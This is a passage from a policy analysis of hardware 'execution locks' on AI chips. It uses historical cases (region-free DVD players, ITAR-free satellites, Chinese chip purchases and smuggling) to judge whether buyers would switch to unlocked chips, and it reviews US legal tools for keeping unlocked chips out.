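The best-documented American example is Apex Digital, a Californian company that sold Chinese-made DVD players. Its AD-600 cost $179 in 2000 and had a hidden menu that let owners turn off region control. *APEX DVD-Video Player Full Featured* (Patrizio, 2000) reported that the player was scarce at nearly every branch of Circuit City, its main retailer, and that one shop had a waiting list for 36. Widescreen Review reported eBay bids of up to $280, more than 50% above the retail price. The film industry's trade association considered legal action, and Apex's spokesman said that the manufacturer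 would fix future units. *DVD Benchmark Apex A600 DVD Player* (Secrets of Home Theater and High Fidelity, 2000) reported that players made after March 2000 lacked the menu or hid it better.

Apex kept growing anyway. It shipped about a million players in 2000, when Americans bought roughly 8.5 million, according to Widescreen Review's *Apex Digital, Inc. Record Sales Reached* (2001). In the year to October 2004 it had 11% of the American market, just behind Sony. IEEE Spectrum's *The Price Is Wrong* attributes its success to prices as low as $25, while Sony's players typically started at $80. Enthusiasts paid extra for the hidden menu, but most of Apex's later customers were probably just looking for a cheap player. Similarly, if Huawei or Moore Threads one day undercut Nvidia, many people could end up owning unlocked AI chips without having looked for them.

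European and American buyers reacted differently to region locks on DVD players. Peter Yu cites a market research estimate that about 64% of the DVD players in use in Europe could play discs from several regions. In the United States, most players worked only with American discs, according to CDRinfo's *Deciphering DVD 'Code' Game*. The benefit of an unlocked player was small for most Americans, who had a huge choice of films in their own region and often got them first. It was larger for Europeans and Australians who wanted American discs that were not yet on sale at home. By the same reasoning, demand for unlocked chips would be highest where people relied most on models the regime refused to approve.

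The 64% figure overstates how many people switched because of the lock, since it counts every player that could bypass the lock, even if its owner never used it that way. The firm behind the estimate also thought the share was shrinking as the market grew, perhaps because later customers cared less about imported films than the early enthusiasts.

Large brands mostly left region-free DVD players to smaller ones such as Apex, Cyberhome and Malata. Sony, for instance, owned a film studio, so selling region-free players would have harmed its own sales. Small companies had less to lose, and they could meet the demand because DVD players are simple to make. Advanced accelerators are harder to make. Region-free players also showed films as well as locked ones did, whereas today's unlocked chips are slower than locked ones. The DVD case therefore shows what happens when S and W are almost zero.

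### Satellites without American parts

The American satellite industry spent 15 years arguing that its customers had left because of export rules. In 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its export rules for weapons. Foreign buyers then needed the State Department's approval for a satellite with American parts. This requirement caused delays and effectively ruled out launches on cheap Chinese rockets.

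In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel Space began to market "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no controlled American parts. Its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line. One customer was the Indonesian company Indosat, whose Palapa-D satellite was to fly on a Chinese rocket in 2009, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite parts, said it had reduced its dependence on American suppliers because licences took too long.

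Estimates of the damage vary widely. Mowry (2000) wrote in *Common Ground* that American manufacturers won 75% of the world's contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999 but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000. Flight International reported that the Satellite Industry Association, which represents American companies, put their share for all of 2000 at 45% and said that manufacturers based in California had lost $1.2 billion of potential business to European competitors. The Space Review estimated the total loss since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion, attributed it mainly to ITAR, and said that Alcatel's market share had risen from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

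These shares are based on a small number of orders. By one count, European manufacturers won 15 orders in 2000 and American ones won 13. But Lockheed Martin had three more orders it could not yet announce, which would have put the Americans ahead by one, according to Via Satellite's *European Satellite Builders Beat US Rivals* (2001).

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that ITAR gets too much of the blame for the fall in the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue. That share fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, but it was back near its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while ITAR still applied. The fall also came too early for sales of ITAR-free satellites to explain most of it. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order, and the first ITAR-free satellite did not fly until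 April 2005. Hoffner points instead to the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted several American space companies, and to European governments' own plans for a space industry.

The market for unrestricted satellites was tiny. In Via Satellite's *Thales CEO Seznec ITAR Reform Would Make Life Easier for Satellite Industry* (2011), the chief executive of Thales Alenia Space put it at an average of one satellite and one payload a year. The satellites also contained American parts. SpaceNews reported that the company had admitted that American suppliers had been mislabelling controlled components as ordinary ones since about 2000. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space had dropped the product line.

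Hoffner is convincing about ITAR-free satellites but less so about the rules as a whole. A customer annoyed by delays could buy an ordinary European satellite, and an American company would lose the sale even though the satellite wouldn't count as ITAR-free. In a government survey, American companies reported that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 17% of their foreign sales but only 1% of the industry's total revenue. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to report high losses. The American share might also have risen above 69% without ITAR.

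The most useful finding for an execution lock is that few customers needed satellites without American parts. Those who did mainly wanted a Chinese launch, so B was large for them, but most of the market had no reason to pay for such satellites. The comparison is imperfect because ITAR delayed sales and restricted launches but did not limit what owners could do with a satellite in orbit. ITAR also burdened every foreign customer, while most customers would not notice a well-run lock.

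### China's accusation against the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, Nvidia's weakened accelerator for China. The US government had allowed sales of the chip to resume only about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

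Heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) traces the first point to a US bill from May 2025, evidently the Chip Security Act. A bill that Congress had not passed was therefore enough to raise suspicion about a chip already on sale. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and, the following week, that they had kill switches (Sun, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of 'Kill Switches' in AI Chips*, 2025). The company could not make such a denial about chips with an execution lock, because their ability to block work would be an advertised feature.

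The summons did not itself stop anyone from buying the chip. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty. Stronger measures followed. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* cites a November 2025 Reuters report that the government had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. Companies that bought chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers could also get energy subsidies of up to 50%.

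Under the decision rule, the subsidy reduces the cost of switching, while the order removes the choice. The subsidy is probably weaker, since half the electricity bill for a one-kilowatt chip is less than $450 a year. Operators of large data centres would still welcome the money, but it would not by itself make up for bad software.

Beijing's motives are hard to separate. Officials may have sincerely feared a backdoor, but the accusation also suited a government that wanted to build up Huawei. By June 2026 Washington had approved sales of the more powerful H200, but Nvidia still had no revenue from it in China. Nvidia's chief executive said he did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

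Chinese buyers behaved differently from their government and were apparently not put off by suspicion of a remote off-switch. Almost a year after the summons, Chinese universities and technology companies still wanted H200s, partly for research, and a Morningstar analyst did not expect "an abrupt switch" to Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese companies had also reportedly ordered about $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, as zhangxinyue (2025) wrote for TMTPost, but those orders came before the accusation, so they show only how much buyers valued the chip before then.

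Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market is weak evidence that companies would choose to abandon locked chips. The US government restricted what Nvidia could sell there, the Chinese government restricted what customers could buy, and some of Huawei's sales growth came from customers with no better option. Nvidia's decline is much stronger evidence that a government can move demand to its own chipmakers. The government of a large country outside the regime could do the same in response to a lock, even if most of its companies would prefer to stay with Nvidia.

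### What smuggling says about buyers' preferences

According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the smuggling of AI chips into China is reportedly widespread and appears to be growing, with Malaysia and Singapore among the alleged routes. Shenzhen has an active grey market in high-end Nvidia chips. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly rented advanced computing power from cloud companies in other countries, which was legal.

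Some buyers have turned to gaming cards. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Chinese workshops rebuild Nvidia's consumer cards for AI work by adding memory or changing their shape to fit servers. Nvidia gives little support to owners who use the cards this way. The institute thinks this practice will continue only if China cannot make enough good accelerators of its own.

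This is good evidence that S and W are high. A customer who buys a smuggled chip risks losing the money and can't ask Nvidia for help if the chip fails. If Huawei's chips were an easy substitute, fewer people would take those risks. Buyers who accept them to stay with Nvidia might also accept a lock.

The evidence from smuggling is weaker than it looks, partly because Huawei can't make enough accelerators to meet Chinese demand. Someone who buys a smuggled Nvidia chip may have tried to order an Ascend first and faced a long wait. Many buyers also want Nvidia's chips for training, where Huawei is weakest. An execution lock would matter most to people who only want to run a finished model, and they can manage with much less powerful chips.

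The smuggled chips are also unlocked. Their buyers prefer an unlocked Nvidia chip to a Huawei one, but they have never had to choose between a locked Nvidia chip and an unlocked Huawei one. Chinese companies rely heavily on open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. If the regime refused to approve those models, a locked Nvidia chip would lose most of its value to these companies, and Huawei's slower chip would be the better purchase. If the regime approved the models, they would have little commercial reason to switch, whatever their government thought of the lock.

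## Whether governments could keep unlocked chips out

A government that adopted an execution lock could also penalise people who used unlocked chips, stop companies from importing them and restrict access to them through the cloud. The United States already uses some of these powers against Chinese technology, though no rule yet depends on whether a chip has a lock. Such powers work well against large companies but badly against individuals. Renting is probably the hardest thing to stop, because the chip and its owner can both be abroad.

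### The American warning about Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators could break American export law. The warning relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service goods they know are involved in an export violation. As under laws against handling stolen property, a buyer can be liable for an offence that somebody else began.

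According to BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), the foreign direct product rule probably covers powerful Chinese chips because American software and tools were used to produce them. If so, sending the designs to the foundry and the finished chips back required a licence, and production without one broke the rules. BIS considers such a violation highly probable, and the regulations treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Now that BIS has published this warning, users cannot easily claim they didn't know.

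In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, traces this method to the war in Ukraine. BIS published lists of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia or Belarus in breach of its rules, and anyone who serviced a listed aircraft then risked a penalty. BIS said this effectively grounded international flights from Russia on those planes. The method would probably be harder to use on accelerators, which can sit in a private building for years, than on aircraft, which have registration numbers and need servicing wherever they land.

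BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but its warning also covers other Chinese chips above the performance limits in entry 3A090 of the US control list. The entry uses total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit for chips not meant for data centres is 4,800. Huawei's 950DT does 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 8,000. Moore Threads' S80 gaming card does 14.7 trillion 32-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 470, far below the limit. Moore Threads' forthcoming Lushan could fall on either side, depending on how the company counted the claimed 64-fold increase in AI computing power.

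The Commerce Department's first press statement was blunter than the guidance, saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. Within about a week, the department had removed that phrase and referred instead to the "risks" of using the chips, The Japan Times reported. The guidance stayed in force, and BIS still addresses it to people and companies in the United States and abroad, so the department kept its claim to authority over foreign users but stopped asserting that every use was illegal.

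On 21 May, China's commerce ministry responded by warning that anyone who implemented the American measures, or helped to, could be violating Chinese law, according to *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (Wang, 2025). The ministry cited the anti-foreign sanctions law, which *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) describes as giving Beijing broad discretion to penalise companies for obeying foreign restrictions. A multinational with offices in both countries could therefore be punished by either government for obeying the other. A company with no business in China has much less reason to hesitate before complying with the American measures.

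No penalty for just using an Ascend chip appears to have become public since then, even though DeepSeek and many other Chinese companies use the chips openly. If BIS is right about how Huawei makes its chips, a large part of the Chinese AI industry is breaking American law, and the US government can do little about it.

Malaysia may be the first real test outside China. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Malaysian government was leaning towards Ascend 910Cs for a national AI project worth about $494 million. It had signed nothing by early September, and no other government had openly defied the guidance.

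The warning may have more effect on companies that support Ascend chips than on those that own them. BIS officials told industry groups that the prohibition could apply to a company that supplies a part for a server containing an Ascend chip or updates software that supports one. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, since the supplier arguably never uses or services the chip itself. But if the officials' view prevailed, American programmers might stop maintaining Ascend support in programs such as vLLM. That could deter more buyers, since poor software is already one of the main reasons to avoid these chips, but Huawei and DeepSeek could continue the work in China.

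General Prohibition 10 would be a poor permanent basis for an execution lock because it depends on how a chip was made, not on what the chip can run. It would not cover an unlocked chip whose maker had followed every export rule, so a general ban on using unlocked chips would need a new law.

### What the Entity List does to buyers

BIS placed Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and Moore Threads in 2023. The list restricts sales to a company, not purchases from it. Anyone supplying a listed company with goods, software or technology under American jurisdiction needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses, but an American who buys a graphics card from Moore Threads does not break this rule.

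The list still affects buyers indirectly. Moore Threads has more trouble getting access to good factories and design software, so its cards are scarcer and slower than they might otherwise be. A buyer in the United States would need an export licence to send a faulty card back to the company, which makes a warranty nearly useless. If someone broke export rules in making the card, General Prohibition 10 could still make buying it illegal.

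Neither company appears to sell these cards through ordinary shops in the United States or Europe. Moore Threads sells its gaming cards mainly in China, though a few have reached reviewers and enthusiasts elsewhere through resellers, without normal support. Huawei sells accelerators to companies and has said it is giving Chinese customers priority. The European Union has no general ban on buying either company's cards, and its measures against Huawei have focused on mobile networks. The cards are therefore scarce outside China mostly because production is limited and foreign demand is weak. They could become easier to buy without any change in the law if Chinese output grew or a lock made them more attractive.

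### Powers to ban imports

Since 2019 the Commerce Department has been able to block transactions in information and communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China. To do so, it must find that a transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk, for example to national security. In 2024 it used this power to ban American sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Existing customers could legally keep the program, but Kaspersky had to stop sending them updates. A similar order against Chinese accelerators would be a serious problem for their owners, who depend on frequent software updates.

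The department can also write rules for a whole class of products. In January 2025 it banned certain Chinese and Russian technology from internet-connected cars. The ban applies to software from model year 2027 and hardware from model year 2030. A rule on accelerators could likewise give companies time to adapt, and could exempt Chinese chips that contained an approved lock. It could not cover an unlocked chip from France or Israel, because neither country is a designated adversary.

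The second power belongs to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio interference. Most electronic devices, including graphics cards, need its authorisation before anyone may import or sell them. The FCC cannot authorise equipment on its Covered List of national security risks, so a listing amounts to an import ban on new models, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains. The FCC adds equipment to the list only when national security agencies find that it poses a risk.

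The table shows how the FCC has extended these bans, and what each step left open.

| Date | What the FCC stopped | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | New authorisations for covered equipment from Huawei and other listed companies | Sales of older authorised models, and other brands' devices with listed companies' parts |
| October 2025 | New devices containing listed companies' ready-made radio transmitters | Devices containing their other parts |
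| March 2026 | New models of consumer routers made in any foreign country | Sales of router models it had already authorised |
| June 2026 | Imports and sales of older equipment that it had listed by 2024 | Use of equipment already bought, and sales of older models that it listed later |
| July 2026 | New devices containing certain hardware components from listed companies | Components from companies not on the list |

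The FCC took nearly four years to extend its ban on Huawei's new models to the company's old ones. DroneXL (2026) points out that the June ban did not change the rules for drones from the Chinese company DJI, whose new models are blocked but whose older ones are still legal to buy and fly. The ban also allowed people to keep using equipment they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), an American trade law firm. If regulators treated unlocked chips the same way, the S80 could stay on sale for years while its successors were illegal. That would matter less for accelerators, since better models soon replace them.

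Components have long been a loophole. FCC (2025) described the October change as closing it for radio transmitters, and in July the commissioners voted to go further. Ma (2026), in *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms*, quotes the chairman's promise to "fully close the component part loophole". The new rules cover "logic-bearing" components, a term used in the FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). A graphics processor seems to fit that description, so the rules might prevent another company from selling a computer containing a Huawei processor.

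It is less clear that the existing list covers Huawei's accelerators, because the company's entry concerns telecommunications equipment. Moore Threads is not among the five companies that DroneXL names in connection with the June ban. Security agencies would probably have to make a new finding before the FCC could block its cards.

The router ban offers a broader model because it applies to a type of product instead of named companies. Reed (2026), in *FCC Adds Foreign-Made Routers to Covered List for National Security Reasons*, reports that it covers consumer routers from every foreign country. Banning all foreign-made AI chips would be very damaging, since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's in Taiwan, but the agencies could instead list accelerators and graphics cards that lack an approved lock. Makers of covered products can already apply for a "conditional approval", and the agencies could require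 chipmakers to add the lock to get it.

Such a listing would stretch the FCC's powers. The agencies justified the recent bans by saying that foreign-made products create weaknesses in American supply chains and networks. But an unlocked chip endangers other people because of what its owner may run on it, and an American chip without a lock would be just as dangerous. The law's reference to "national security" is broad, but a court might decide that Congress did not mean the FCC to regulate AI models through radio authorisations. Legislation that required the lock directly would be legally safer.

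The EU could require an execution lock on chips sold there, but this would need its own legislation. Manufacturers must already show that their electronics meet EU standards, and from December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will add security requirements for most products with digital elements.

### Renting an unlocked chip abroad

None of these import rules stops an American from using an unlocked chip in a foreign data centre. The user sends a question over the internet and gets back a few kilobytes of text, and the exchange looks like other encrypted traffic. The user may not need to rent a chip, since a foreign company could offer the forbidden model as a service. That company could monitor its customers for misuse, but an authority in another country could not rely on it to do so.

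American rules on remote access have so far dealt with the opposite problem, Chinese companies that rent American chips. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says BIS does not regard cloud computing as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items already subject to export rules. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that officials would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill had not become law by mid-November. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

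In November 2026 BIS acted without the bill by restricting the chips instead of the cloud service. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 Nvidia H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing the chips between buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Those abroad must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

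Washington could not simply apply this rule in reverse to stop Americans from renting Huawei chips. The rule depends on exporters that want to obey American law, and Huawei does not seek BIS approval to deliver chips to data centres in Shenzhen. The threshold would also be too high, because the roughly 770 Huawei 950DTs that could run 100,000 AI agents in the earlier example have a total TPP of 6.2 million, about half the limit.

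The rule does suggest a way to pressure cloud companies that need American chips. It introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. As a condition of these licences, BIS could require buyers not to rent out unlocked chips, or to check what customers ran on them. A Malaysian cloud company with 20,000 Nvidia chips and 500 from Huawei would probably give up the 500. The condition would not put pressure on a Chinese company that used only Huawei's chips, because it would have no American supply to lose.

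Governments could also act against the customer. An American who rents an Ascend 910C arguably "uses" it under General Prohibition 10, wherever the chip is. The Commerce Department's power over foreign technology extends to services, so it could forbid Americans to buy computing time from Chinese cloud companies. Banks could help by refusing payments to banned providers. Congress tried blocking payments to illegal gambling websites in 2006, and some large operators left the American market while others kept serving it for years. A ban on cloud payments would probably have a similar effect, deterring established companies and casual users more than criminals who can hide their identities.

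### Which users the authorities could reach

The table compares the main kinds of user, on the assumption that a government had banned the sale and use of unlocked chips.

| User | Chance of discovery | Most useful tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centre in a participating country | High | Audits, fines and loss of government contracts | Some chips hidden among many |
| Company or university with a few servers | Moderate | Import ban and fines | Chips bought before the ban |
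| Data centre outside the regime | Often high | Threat to withhold locked chips | Operators that don't want them |
| Customer of a foreign cloud company | Low | Pressure on the provider and its banks | Providers beyond the government's reach |
| Individual with one card | Very low | Import ban | Cards already in the country |

A large data centre is hard to hide. Ten thousand accelerators that draw a kilowatt each need 10 megawatts before cooling, so the owner has to arrange the supply with an electricity company. Employees might report a violation, and auditors can compare invoices with the machines in the building. The largest American cloud companies also have government contracts to protect. Since 2020, federal law has generally barred agencies from contracting with companies that rely on Huawei's telecommunications equipment, and Congress could extend that rule to unlocked accelerators.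 Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so regulators could cover much of it with a few inspections.

Smaller organisations are harder to check. The 770 chips in the example would draw less than a megawatt before cooling, about as much as a medium-sized factory, and an attacker could divide them among several sites. Inspectors would need a tip or a suspicious import record to find the chips. A legitimate university or company would usually obey the rules, because its lawyers and insurers would object to the risk of breaking them.

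Electricity use would not reveal a single card at home. An S80 draws about 250 watts, less than half as much as an RTX 5090, so its electricity use would look like ordinary gaming. A government could make possession illegal, but the police would normally find the card only after searching the computer for another reason, and the ban would then add a charge to an existing case. The ban might deter a hobbyist with a job to lose, but it would hardly deter a gang already risking prison for a cyberattack.
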